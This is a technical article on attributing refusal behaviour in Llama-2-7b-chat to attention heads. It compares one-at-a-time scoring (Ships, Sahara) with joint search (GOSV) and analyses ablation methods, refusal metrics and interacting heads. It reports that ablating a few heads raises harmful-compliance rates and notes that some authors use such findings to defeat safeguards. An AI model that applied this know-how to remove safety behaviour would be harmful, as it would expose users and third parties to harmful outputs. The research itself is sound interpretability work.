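# Local and global attribution of attention heads, and whether safety behaviour depends on heads acting together

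## Attention heads, ablation and refusal

Attention heads are small computing units inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, have tried to find the heads that produce these refusals. Identifying which parts of a model produce a behaviour is called attribution.

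Researchers have two main ways to identify the attention heads that affect refusal. In local attribution, they remove one head at a time and measure how much refusal changes. They then either rank all heads by that effect or build up a set by repeatedly adding the head whose removal has the largest effect given those already removed. Joint optimisation, which its users call global attribution or global optimisation, searches over settings of all heads at once. Its advocates argue that local attribution misses heads that act as a group. Assessing that claim requires knowing what a head contributes to the model, what it means to remove one, and how researchers measure refusal.

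### The residual stream and the head

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Within each layer, attention heads work in parallel, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately.

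The running example is Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta chat model that several refusal studies use. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

For a token $i$ with vector $x_i$ in the stream, an attention head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It also computes a key, $W_K x_j$, and a value, $W_V x_j$, for every token $j$ up to and including $i$. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, then applies a softmax, which turns these scores into positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. It averages the values using those weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what information is moved.

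Program code usually handles the last step for all heads of a layer together, stacking their results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the large matrix and adding up the products. For a layer of Llama-2-7b-chat, leaving out the rescaling step called layer normalisation, the attention part does this:

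$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{32} W_O^{h} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h}\, W_V^{h}\, x_j$$

Each head thus contributes one definite vector at each token, and a researcher can take that vector out and leave the other 31 alone.

The outputs of attention heads add up, but the effects of removing them need not. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that changing the stream at one layer changes the input to all later layers. They respond non-linearly because of the MLPs and the normalisation, and because later attention also draws on other tokens. Two heads in the same layer never receive each other's output, but removing both can still have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the two separate removals, because everything downstream responds to the total.

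### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. An attention head has to be removed before the layer's output matrix mixes all the heads together. An easy mistake is to blank out a head-sized slice of the layer's output instead, which contains a bit of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in an existing implementation and compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. On a word-copying task, the two sets of per-head effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the five most important heads under each method did not overlap.

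Something has to stand where the head's output was, and the choice matters. The main options are these.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing (a vector of zeros) | What happens if the head adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | The head's average output over many prompts | What happens if the head adds the same thing whatever the prompt? |
| Resample | The head's output on another, randomly drawn prompt | What happens if the head responds to the wrong prompt? |

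A head's output on a given prompt is its average output plus a deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the two should agree when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tests this on individual units rather than heads. The accuracy losses from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models with average activations near zero, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ clearly from zero.

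Each of these replacements can itself harm the model's performance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which may push later layers towards the answer to some other prompt, or into a state that never occurred in training. To estimate spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median component in GPT-2 small, on a sentence-completion task, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. None of the four replacements carries any information about the prompt, so by their reasoning the extra damage from the other three is all spoofing.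 Spoofing would then account for most of the zero-ablation effect, at least in this small model.

The size of an effect can also depend on the replacement in ways that are hard to predict. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the same neurons of a 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points when the replacement came from a counterfactual prompt, and by 6.2 points when it was a mean. Partial and full ablation can even have opposite effects. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that zeroing a handful of heads in the model Qwen3-8B raised its score on a mathematics contest from 30.0 to 36.6, while halving the output of such heads lowered it to 20.0. The contest has only 30 questions, so these changes amount to two or three answers, but they give no sign that the score changes steadily as the heads' output is reduced.

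Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat using two kinds of ablation. One shrinks a head's output. The other flattens its attention weights, so that the head averages over all earlier tokens instead of picking some out. The ten top-scoring heads under one ablation barely overlapped with the ten under the other, so a claim that refusal depends on a certain head should specify the ablation used.

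Removing almost any component also does some general damage, so the effect of an ablation has to be compared with that of other ablations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits (subsets of components supposedly responsible for a task) for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks generally hurt performance on the task more than ablating a random set with the same number and mix of components. But it hurt hardly more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under one extraction method and 5.4 under another. The circuits therefore mattered but were not specific to their tasks. A loss of refusal after an ablation needs the same two comparisons, with the effect of ablating random heads and with the effect on other abilities.

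### Removal and restoration

All the ablations above remove something from an intact run. The reverse experiment starts from a run in which the behaviour is absent and restores a component's normal output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls these two directions noising and denoising when the inserted values come from a second prompt. For refusal, the intact run might use a harmful request that the model declines, and the other run a similar harmless request that it answers. Removing a head's normal output from the intact run then tests whether the head is necessary to maintain the refusal, while inserting that output into the other run tests whether it is sufficient to produce one.

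The two tests can give different answers about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. In the corrupted run, random words replace "Nobel Peace". Removing either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so the removal test identifies both. The restoration test identifies only the neuron and so misses the head's role. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't recover the completion because "Peace" is still missing, whereas the neuron's saved value already includes the head's contribution.

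*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports ablation and insertion tests on the same heads, measuring the effect on an internal signal common to refusals on safety grounds and refusals for lack of knowledge. In three models, ablating the five heads most aligned with the signal reduced it more than ablating random heads did, and inserting those heads' outputs into control prompts raised it above the random baseline. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, though the paper cautions that they do not establish a complete causal circuit.

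### What counts as safety, and how to measure it

In papers on "safety heads", safety almost always means refusing harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues define it through training, in which an aligned model has learned to give a high probability to replies such as "I cannot" when the request is harmful. This usage leaves out, for example, honesty and the quality of advice on delicate subjects.

There are two ways to measure refusal. The first computes a continuous score from the model's internals or its next-token probabilities, without generating a full reply. Zhou and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after ablation. The divergence grows with any change, regardless of direction. They interpret it as a loss of refusal, arguing that refusals are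 so uniform that a departure from them is probably a move towards compliance.

Other studies use a score with a sign. A common choice is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues (2024), which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) defines as follows. Average the residual stream at layer $l$ over a set of harmful prompts to get $\mu^{(l)}$, and over a set of harmless ones to get $\nu^{(l)}$. The difference,

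$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)} - \nu^{(l)},$$

is that layer's candidate direction, and a validation test picks the layer whose direction works best. How far the stream points along $r$ then serves as the refusal score. Because head outputs add up in the stream, the score splits neatly into one term per head, which makes it convenient for attribution. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) a trained probe, a simple classifier reading the model's activations, plays a similar part, and it gives some heads positive contributions to refusal and others negative ones. Such terms record what a head adds directly, and leave out whatever it changes in later layers. A single direction is also a simplification; *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) calls it a first-order characterisation and allows for refusal signals that span several directions.

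The second measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers (the papers call it attack success rate, or ASR). The model writes full replies, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether each one is harmful. This measure is closer to what people care about, but it takes a lot of computing time. Zhou and colleagues estimated that evaluating the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat through full replies would take about 850 hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 6 hours for their own score.

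The compliance rate is also insensitive to small effects. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models* that the intact Llama-2-7b-chat complied with 0.38% of 520 harmful requests, or about two. If ablating one head lowered the probability of a refusing first word from 0.98 to 0.60, a model that always picks the most probable word would still refuse, and the compliance rate would not change even though the head mattered. Huang describes the same problem with accuracy on the copying task, where GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time. The model could become much less confident without changing any of its answers, but the log-probability of the right answer would still fall.

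The rate can also mislead at the other extreme, when ablation leaves the model incoherent. The judge that Chu and colleagues use counts only replies that are unambiguous and themselves harmful, so a model that produces only nonsense scores zero, the same as a model that refuses everything. They and Zhou and colleagues both saw the rate fall again when they ablated too many heads, and both attributed this to incoherent text rather than a return of refusal. A low rate after an ablation can mean that the heads were irrelevant or that the model is broken, and telling which requires reading the text or measuring fluency separately.

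### The disputed argument

Testing each head of Llama-2-7b-chat alone takes 1,024 ablations. Testing every pair would take 523,776, and there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible on-or-off masks (lists of which heads to ablate), a number with 309 digits. Local attribution avoids testing every combination. Zhou and colleagues score heads singly with a method called Ships. Because they expected heads to act together, they also developed Sahara, which assembles small groups of heads greedily.

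Chu and colleagues argue that this cannot work well, and propose a joint search called GOSV instead. Like several others in this field, they also use their findings to defeat safeguards. Their argument about attribution has four premises.

1. Local attribution treats heads as independent. It credits each head with a contribution of its own, whatever the other heads are doing. This is a claim about procedures, and one can check it against their definitions.
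2. Heads interact. The effect of ablating two of them together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Measurements on trained models bear on this, whatever the behaviour in question.
3. Refusal depends on interacting heads. This goes further than the general claim, because a model could be full of interactions and still refuse by means of a few heads that each add their own share.
4. Joint optimisation finds these heads, including ones that local attribution overlooks. To test this one needs a comparison in which both searches use the same kind of ablation, the same measure of refusal and the same number of heads.

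## Scoring heads one at a time and choosing them greedily

Chu and colleagues claim that local attribution treats heads as independent. Whether it does depends on the details of two methods that Zhou and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Ships (Safety Head ImPortant Score) scores heads one at a time, and Sahara (Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm) chooses heads with a greedy search.

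### Two ways to ablate a head

Zhou and colleagues run both methods with the same two ablations, which flatten a head's attention or shrink its output. Undifferentiated attention, their name for the flattening, multiplies the head's query matrix $W_Q$ by a number close to zero. All the dot products between queries and keys then shrink towards zero, and a softmax over equal scores gives equal weights. Each token attends evenly to itself and everything before it:

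$$A_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{i} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

For example, the fifth token of a prompt gives a weight of 0.2 to each of the first five tokens. Shrinking the key matrix instead has the same effect, because only the product of query and key enters the softmax.

The other ablation, scaling contribution, multiplies the value matrix $W_V$ by a small number. The values enter after the softmax, so the attention weights don't change and the head's output shrinks by that factor. In practice this is nearly the same as zero ablation.

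A flattened head, by contrast, still has an output of normal size, which is the unweighted average of the value vectors in the prompt. The head can no longer pick out particular tokens, but it still adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector varies with the prompt. Flattening can therefore do harm both by removing the head's usual signal and by feeding later layers a misleading one (which Li and Janson call spoofing).

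### Ships for a single request

For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, the score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before the ablation, $p$, and after it, $p_{-h}$:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{-h}) = \sum_{v} p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{p_{-h}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The score has no sign, and an invented example with three possible next tokens shows what this can cause.

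| | Opens a refusal | Opens an answer | Opens nonsense | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Head A ablated | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.268 |
| Head B ablated | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.268 |
| Head C ablated | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.298 |

Heads A and B get the same score, although ablating A makes the model more compliant and ablating B only damages it. Head C gets the highest score, even though ablating it makes the model refuse more firmly.

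Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues use a signed quantity to define safety parameters, as those whose ablation most reduces the probability of refusing. But the formula they then give is again a KL divergence, which is unsigned. They connect the definition to the formula by arguing that refusals are uniform, so any departure from them looks like a move towards compliance. They add that many parameters are redundant, so ablating most heads changes little, and a head whose ablation does change the output is probably a safety parameter.

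The argument works best for a model that refuses with near certainty, because its refusals can hardly become firmer. If the intact model in the example refused with probability 0.99, an increase to 0.998 would score only 0.008, while a fall to 0.60 in favour of answering would score 0.474. The argument therefore covers cases like head C, but not cases like head B or ablations that only change how the model words its refusal. It is also weaker for Vicuna-7b-v1.5, the second model in the study, which complied with 27% of harmful requests before any ablation.

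In the paper, when the researchers added a long system prompt requiring harmless behaviour and then ablated the safety head, Llama-2-7b-chat sometimes returned part of the system prompt instead of refusing or complying.

### The effect of one head per request

To test Ships, Zhou and colleagues took three sets of harmful requests and found the highest-scoring head for each request. They ablated that head, which holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. Flattening the head's attention raised the average harmful-compliance rate from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna. Scaling down the head's output had less effect in both models.

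The chosen head could differ from one request to the next, so the averages do not show that a single head maintains refusal in general. The averages also depend on the prompt format. The increase to 0.64 was with a simple question-and-answer frame. With Meta's chat format and default system prompt, the intact model complied with no harmful requests, and ablation raised the rate to somewhat more than 0.3.

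It is not entirely clear how the researchers picked the heads behind these results. The paper reports two sets of rates, labelled "Greedy" and "Top-5", and describes greedy and top-k sampling as ways of choosing each next word of the reply. But in the slides for their conference talk, Zhou and colleagues say the two sets come from ablating the highest-scoring head and ablating a random one of the top five. If the slides are correct, several heads can each weaken refusal on their own.

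The judge counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of about 40 listed words and phrases, was very short, or kept repeating the same string. The list includes "However" and "In fact", which could easily appear in a harmful answer, so the judge will have counted some harmful answers as refusals. It will also have counted some fluent but irrelevant replies as harmful. Chu and colleagues used a trained classifier instead, so the rates in the two papers are not directly comparable.

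### Scoring a head over a whole dataset

A head that matters for one request may not matter for the next. To find heads that matter across requests, Zhou and colleagues devised a second version of Ships based on the model's activations. They take the residual stream at the top layer for every harmful request and stack the vectors into a matrix $M$, with one row per request. A singular value decomposition factors this matrix as

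$$M = U \Sigma V^{T}$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the residual stream, with the most prominent first. Each column of $U$ belongs to one of those directions and holds one number per request, which gives the request's relative strength along it. The researchers keep the first $r$ columns of $U$, repeat the calculation with head $h$ ablated to get $U_{-h}$, and add up the principal angles between the two sets of columns. In standard notation the score is

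$$\text{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \arccos \sigma_k\!\left(U^{T} U_{-h}\right)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the product. Each angle lies between 0 degrees, when the two subspaces share a direction, and 90 degrees, when they are perpendicular there.

This score also has no sign, and it can be zero even when an ablation removes refusal entirely. For example, two requests might have identical activations of length 3 along an axis that stands for refusing. The leading column of $U$ then has two equal entries. If an ablation turns both activations onto a different axis, which stands for answering, they are still identical to each other, so the column stays the same and the score is zero. If an ablation instead sets the second activation to zero and leaves the first unchanged, the angle is 45 degrees.

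This is because rotating all the activations together changes $V$ but not $U$. Real ablations affect some requests more than others, so heads that matter for refusal can still score high. But the score measures a change in how the requests relate to one another, so a researcher has to check separately whether the model has also stopped refusing.

### Sahara's greedy search

Zhou and colleagues took the idea that heads act together from earlier findings about components of language models. Sahara uses the dataset score to look for groups of heads that act together.

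1. Start with an empty group.
2. For each head outside the group, ablate that head together with the whole group, and compute the score against the intact model.
3. Add the head that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group has the desired size, typically no more than five.

Sahara takes 1,024 + 1,023 + 1,022 + 1,021 + 1,020 = 5,110 evaluations to choose a group of five from the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat, and each evaluation is a pass over all the requests. Testing every pair would take 523,776 evaluations, about 100 times as many, and there are about 9.3 trillion possible groups of five. Zhou and colleagues present a brute-force search for the best combination as infeasible in their slides. Sahara avoids that search by testing very few combinations. For example, its second round tests only the 1,023 pairs that include the head chosen in the first round, which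 is one in 512 of all pairs.

The search takes 6 GPU hours instead of about 850 because it doesn't generate full replies. Greedy selection adds computation, since five rounds take about five times as many evaluations as a single ranking.

The extra rounds of greedy selection help when heads have overlapping effects. Suppose that ablating head X lowers some measure of refusal by 0.30, head Y by 0.28 and head Z by 0.10. The effects of X and Y largely overlap, so ablating both lowers the measure by only 0.32, while ablating X and Z lowers it by 0.40. A researcher who scores the heads one at a time and takes the top two gets X and Y. Greedy selection also starts with X but then picks Z, because Z adds 0.10 and Y adds only 0.02.

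Writing $S$ for the effect of an ablation and $I$ for the interaction (the joint effect minus the sum of the separate ones), the quantity that greedy selection looks at in its second round is

$$S(X, Y) - S(X) = S(Y) + I(X, Y)$$

With the numbers above, Y adds 0.28 − 0.26 = 0.02 to the score once X has been chosen. Ranking heads individually uses only $S(Y) = 0.28$ and leaves out the interaction of −0.26. After choosing X, greedy selection includes each remaining head's interaction with X.

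### Results for groups of heads

Zhou and colleagues then ablated one to five heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and measured how much the harmful-compliance rate rose above the intact model's. They did this with heads chosen once for a whole dataset, using Sahara, and with heads chosen separately for each request, using the single-request score.

| Heads chosen for | Ablation | Requests | 1 head | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
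|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | Flattened attention | Malicious Instruct | +0.63 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +0.70 | +0.66 |
| Whole dataset | Flattened attention | Jailbreakbench | +0.58 | +0.65 | +0.68 | +0.62 | +0.63 |
| Whole dataset | Scaled-down output | Malicious Instruct | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Whole dataset | Scaled-down output | Jailbreakbench | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
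| Each request | Flattened attention | Malicious Instruct | +0.66 | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Each request | Flattened attention | Jailbreakbench | +0.62 | +0.46 | +0.39 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Each request | Scaled-down output | Malicious Instruct | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.28 |
| Each request | Scaled-down output | Jailbreakbench | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.41 | +0.45 | +0.44 |

With flattened attention and heads chosen for the dataset, a single head raises compliance on Malicious Instruct by 0.63, nearly all of the 0.72 reached by the best group, which has three heads. Adding the fourth and fifth heads lowers the rate, which the researchers attribute to nonsensical output. Sahara had picked each of those two heads because it changed the activations more than any other remaining candidate. So even within a group of five, a larger change in the activations did not mean more compliance.

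The rows for scaled-down output with dataset-wide heads are a bigger problem for the method. Sahara again selected the heads whose ablation most changed the activations, but ablating them left compliance within 0.03 of the intact model's. This is direct evidence against treating a high score as lost safety, at least for this ablation.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the contrast between the two ablations differently. They think a safety head works by picking out the tokens that make a request harmful, which it can't do when its attention is spread evenly. They attribute the weak effect of scaling to redundancy. A head's influence may persist after its ablation, so some safety heads may wrongly look unimportant. But spoofing would produce the same contrast. If the model refuses almost as often without a head's output, but stops refusing when the head passes on an average of the whole prompt,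 the misleading signal may be causing the change.

The table does not show which of these explanations is right, because each ablation was applied to its own selection of heads, and the two top-ten lists barely overlap. Another experiment in the paper seems to apply both ablations to the same head. On the request set AdvBench, compliance was 0.59 with the head's attention flattened and 0.07 with its output scaled down. If it was the same head, the model can still refuse without that head's contribution, but refuses much less often when the contribution is corrupted. Redundancy could be part of the reason, since other heads might make up for a missing signal but fail to override a wrong one.

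### Signs of a group effect

The last row of the table contains this study's best evidence that heads act together. With scaled-down output and heads chosen for each request, ablating one head raises compliance on Jailbreakbench by 0.03, two by 0.18 and three by 0.41. The figures for Malicious Instruct rise similarly, from 0.07 to 0.32. Sahara apparently wasn't used for these results. The paper describes the experiment as ablating several of the important heads for a request, which suggests that the researchers took them from the top of the single-head ranking.

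Such a rise does not by itself prove an interaction, because compliance depends on a threshold. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusing first word scores higher than a complying one, and the margin on some request is 3. Three heads each contribute 1.2 to that margin. Ablating one head leaves a margin of 1.8, ablating two leaves 0.6, and ablating all three leaves −0.6, so the model complies. The effects on the margin add up, but the compliance rate for the request stays at 0 after the first two ablations and jumps to 1 after the third. To show an interaction, one would also have to ablate the second and third heads separately, and preferably measure the margin. The table gives results only for groups that grow from the same first head.

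Vicuna doesn't show the same pattern. With scaled output and heads chosen for each request, its increases on Jailbreakbench were 0.09 for one head, 0.14 for three and 0.11 for five. The increase grew most clearly under the other ablation with heads chosen for the whole dataset, from 0.24 for one head to 0.41 for three on Jailbreakbench. On Malicious Instruct, the same procedure gave increases of 0.13 for one head and 0.09 for three.

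According to a slide in the authors' talk, combinations of heads have a greater impact than single heads. This is true in some rows, by margins from a few points to about 40, but in others adding a second head reduced the effect. With flattened attention and heads chosen for each request, going from one head to two cut the increase on Malicious Instruct from 0.66 to 0.28. Incoherent replies or heads with opposite effects on refusal could explain this drop, but the rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

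### What else the study found about the heads

Zhou and colleagues also flattened each of the 1,024 heads in turn and measured compliance. Only a few heads mattered, and they were largely the same on Jailbreakbench and Malicious Instruct. This scan also serves as a control, because it shows that flattening an arbitrary head usually leaves refusal intact. A second control showed that ablating the safety heads of Llama-2-7b-chat only slightly reduced its scores on five standard tests of language understanding and reasoning. With flattened attention, the model typically scored higher than after treatment with two established pruning methods, which remove parameters to make a model smaller. With scaled-down output, it scored about the same as the pruned models. The evidence that a few heads matter for refusal is therefore fairly good for flattened attention, subject to the reservation about misleading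 signals.

The highest-scoring heads stayed much the same across datasets when the ablation flattened their attention, but varied when it scaled their output.

Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, both fine-tuned from the base model Llama-2-7b, shared many of their top-ten heads under either ablation. The researchers suspected that these heads acquire their role before safety training. To check, they replaced only the aligned model's attention parameters with the base model's. The combined model refused nearly as well as the aligned one. This fits the idea that attention heads formed in pretraining gather the relevant information, and other parts of the network, changed by safety training, turn it into a refusal. It is also a reason to doubt that the whole mechanism consists of attention heads.

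Safety heads also seem to matter after the first word of a reply. Models sometimes begin to answer a harmful request and then correct themselves with a "however". When each reply was made to begin with an agreeing phrase, the intact Llama-2-7b-chat complied with 35% of AdvBench requests. Flattening the safety head raised this to 68%, while scaling its output down raised it only to 40%. Neither version of Ships measures a head's effect over a whole reply, so a head that acts mainly on these later corrections could get a low score.

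*ASGuard* (2025) makes a related criticism after running Sahara with its default settings. The search returned heads in both early and late layers, and *ASGuard* describes it as effective for finding heads with a general role in safety. But the dataset score pools shifts over many requests and does not capture what happens while the model generates text. *ASGuard* therefore argues that circuits are more informative about specific weaknesses, such as one that depends on the grammatical tense of a request.

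### Does local attribution assume independence?

Chu and colleagues write that local, greedy attribution "assumes independent component contributions". This is correct when a ranking is used to choose a group. Taking the top three heads from a list of separate effects is the best choice only if those effects roughly add up, which they did not in the example of X, Y and Z. Zhou and colleagues apparently chose the groups they ablated for each request from such a list.

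Interpreting a single-head score on its own requires fewer assumptions. The score measures the effect of ablating one head while all the others keep working, so it already includes how the rest of the model responds. If ablating one head raises compliance by 0.63, that result holds however strongly the heads interact. But a low score doesn't show that a head plays no part in refusal, and the sum of several heads' scores may not equal the effect of ablating them together.

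The premise is false for Sahara, because each round scores the candidates in a model that already lacks the chosen heads, so the scores include interactions with those heads. The study does make the narrower assumption that the joint effects relevant to safety are probably confined to attention heads. Sahara searches only among heads, so it cannot find a group made up of a head and an MLP neuron. When Chu and colleagues compare their joint search with local attribution, they name Ships, not Sahara.

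Sahara's main weakness is that it never revises a choice. If the best pair does not include the best single head, Sahara cannot return that pair, and two redundant heads that show no effect separately may never enter the group. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), including Zhou, argue in *SafeSeek* that heuristic search of this kind is often unstable and prohibitively compute-intensive, and that it tends to isolate separate components instead of finding a complete circuit. Instability could arise when two heads are almost tied in the first round, because a slightly different set of requests can reverse their order, and every later round then starts from a different group.

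## Redundant, chained and opposing heads

Whether an attribution method misses a group of heads depends on how the effects of those heads combine. Let $v(S)$ be the drop in refusal when a researcher ablates the set of heads $S$ in the intact model. A drop of 1 takes the model from refusing every harmful request to refusing none. In this notation, the interaction between heads A and B is

$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B)$$

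It is zero if the effect of ablating both heads equals the sum of their separate effects, positive if the effect is larger than that sum, and negative if it is smaller.

### Redundant heads

Suppose four heads produce all of a model's refusals. Heads A and B are redundant, meaning either can do their shared job alone. Ablating just one does not change refusal, so $v(A) = v(B) = 0$, but ablating both lowers it by 0.85. Heads C and D contribute 0.10 and 0.05, regardless of what the other heads do. The interaction between A and B is therefore 0.85, and it is zero for every other pair.

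| Heads ablated | Drop in refusal |
|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0 |
| C alone | 0.10 |
| D alone | 0.05 |
| C, D and either A or B | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.85 |
| A, B and C | 0.95 |
| All four | 1.00 |

A researcher who uses greedy selection to find the best group of three heads will start with C, which has the largest single effect, and then add D. In the third round, A and B each add nothing, just like the heads that have no role in refusal, so the choice is arbitrary. The resulting group lowers refusal by 0.15, while A, B and C would lower it by 0.95. Ranking heads by their individual effects does equally badly. In a model the size of Llama-2-7b-chat, 1,022 heads would tie for third place, and a random choice would fall on A or B about once in 500 tries. If it did, a fourth round of greedy selection would find the other redundant head, which would then add 0.85.

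Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller argues that ablating single components systematically misses such causes, and that finding them may require searching over sets of components. He also rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable, because models may store some behaviours more redundantly than others, and researchers would then overlook particular kinds of mechanism rather than a random sample.

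It is less clear how often exact redundancy occurs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes redundancy as ubiquitous in both biological and artificial neural networks. But Mueller notes that nobody had, at the time he was writing, shown a group of components in a large language model that were fully redundant while all of them were active. Components with similar effects usually each contribute a measurable amount, so single ablations can still detect them. Researchers had documented a related case in which a backup head takes over only after the main head is ablated. Single ablation then finds the main head but not the backup.

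Greedy selection can find the best group even if its heads have only small individual effects. If ablating A or B alone lowered refusal by 0.12 instead of zero, and ablating both still lowered it by 0.85, greedy selection would start with A because 0.12 is more than C's 0.10. B would then add 0.73 and C another 0.10, which completes the best group. Greedy selection fails in the original example because A and B each have a smaller individual effect than heads that matter much less.

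### Chained heads

Two heads P and Q are chained if the model needs both. For example, one might detect a dangerous subject and the other a request for instructions, with a later component producing a refusal only when it receives both signals. Ablating either head then has the full effect, and ablating the other as well adds nothing:

$$v(P) = v(Q) = v(PQ) = 0.6 \qquad I(P,Q) = 0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$$

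A single-head ranking puts both heads near the top, but their scores add up to 1.2, which is twice their joint effect and more than the largest possible drop. Greedy selection picks one of the two and leaves out the other, because adding it would not increase the effect. That is sensible if the goal is to remove refusal by ablating as few heads as possible, but the resulting explanation omits half of the mechanism.

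The word "cooperation" can describe either redundant or chained heads, although their interactions have opposite signs. The claim that local attribution misses cooperating heads is therefore true only of redundant heads. Ablating one redundant head from the intact model has little effect, while ablating one chained head has a large effect. If greedy selection leaves out a chained head, the cause is the way it builds the set, not a small individual effect.

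### Opposing heads

Some heads have opposing effects. In a model with a refusal rate of 0.6 on harmful requests, ablating head R might lower the rate by 0.3 and ablating head T might raise it by 0.3. If these effects add exactly, ablating both changes nothing, so $v(R) = 0.3$, $v(T) = -0.3$, $v(RT) = 0$ and the interaction is zero. A researcher who tests only the pair would conclude that neither head matters, whereas single ablations with a signed score identify both. In a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests, the refusal rate can't rise much, so T would be hard to detect by that measure.

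In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found opposing heads in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Several heads, which they called name movers, attend to a name and make the model more likely to produce it. Two others attend to names in the same way but make the model less likely to produce them. Replacing these two heads' direct contribution to the output increased the model's preference for the correct name.

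Opposing heads also make it harder to judge whether a proposed circuit is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can match the full model's performance, and they call this an unsolved problem. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a set of 189 heads that does better alone than the intact model. The set's margin in favour of the right answer was 0.89 on one kind of label, compared with 0.55 for the intact model, and 1.26 compared with 1.14 on another. A random set of heads had negative margins on both, so the chosen heads clearly perform the task. They could be outperforming the full model because the opposing heads are absent, but the margins alone do not establish this.

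### The guarantee for greedy selection

In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that a greedy search for a set of fixed size always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value, provided that the function is monotone and submodular. According to *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026), no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can guarantee more. For ablation, monotone means that adding a head to the ablated set never lowers $v$. Submodular means that returns diminish. If $T$ contains every head in $S$ and possibly others, then a further head $h$ adds at least as much to $S$ as to $T$:

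$$v(S \cup \{h\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; v(T \cup \{h\}) - v(T)$$

Redundant heads have the opposite property. B adds nothing to the empty set but 0.85 to the set containing A. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and greedy selection reaches only 0.15 of a possible 0.95, or 16%. Making C and D less important would bring this percentage arbitrarily close to zero.

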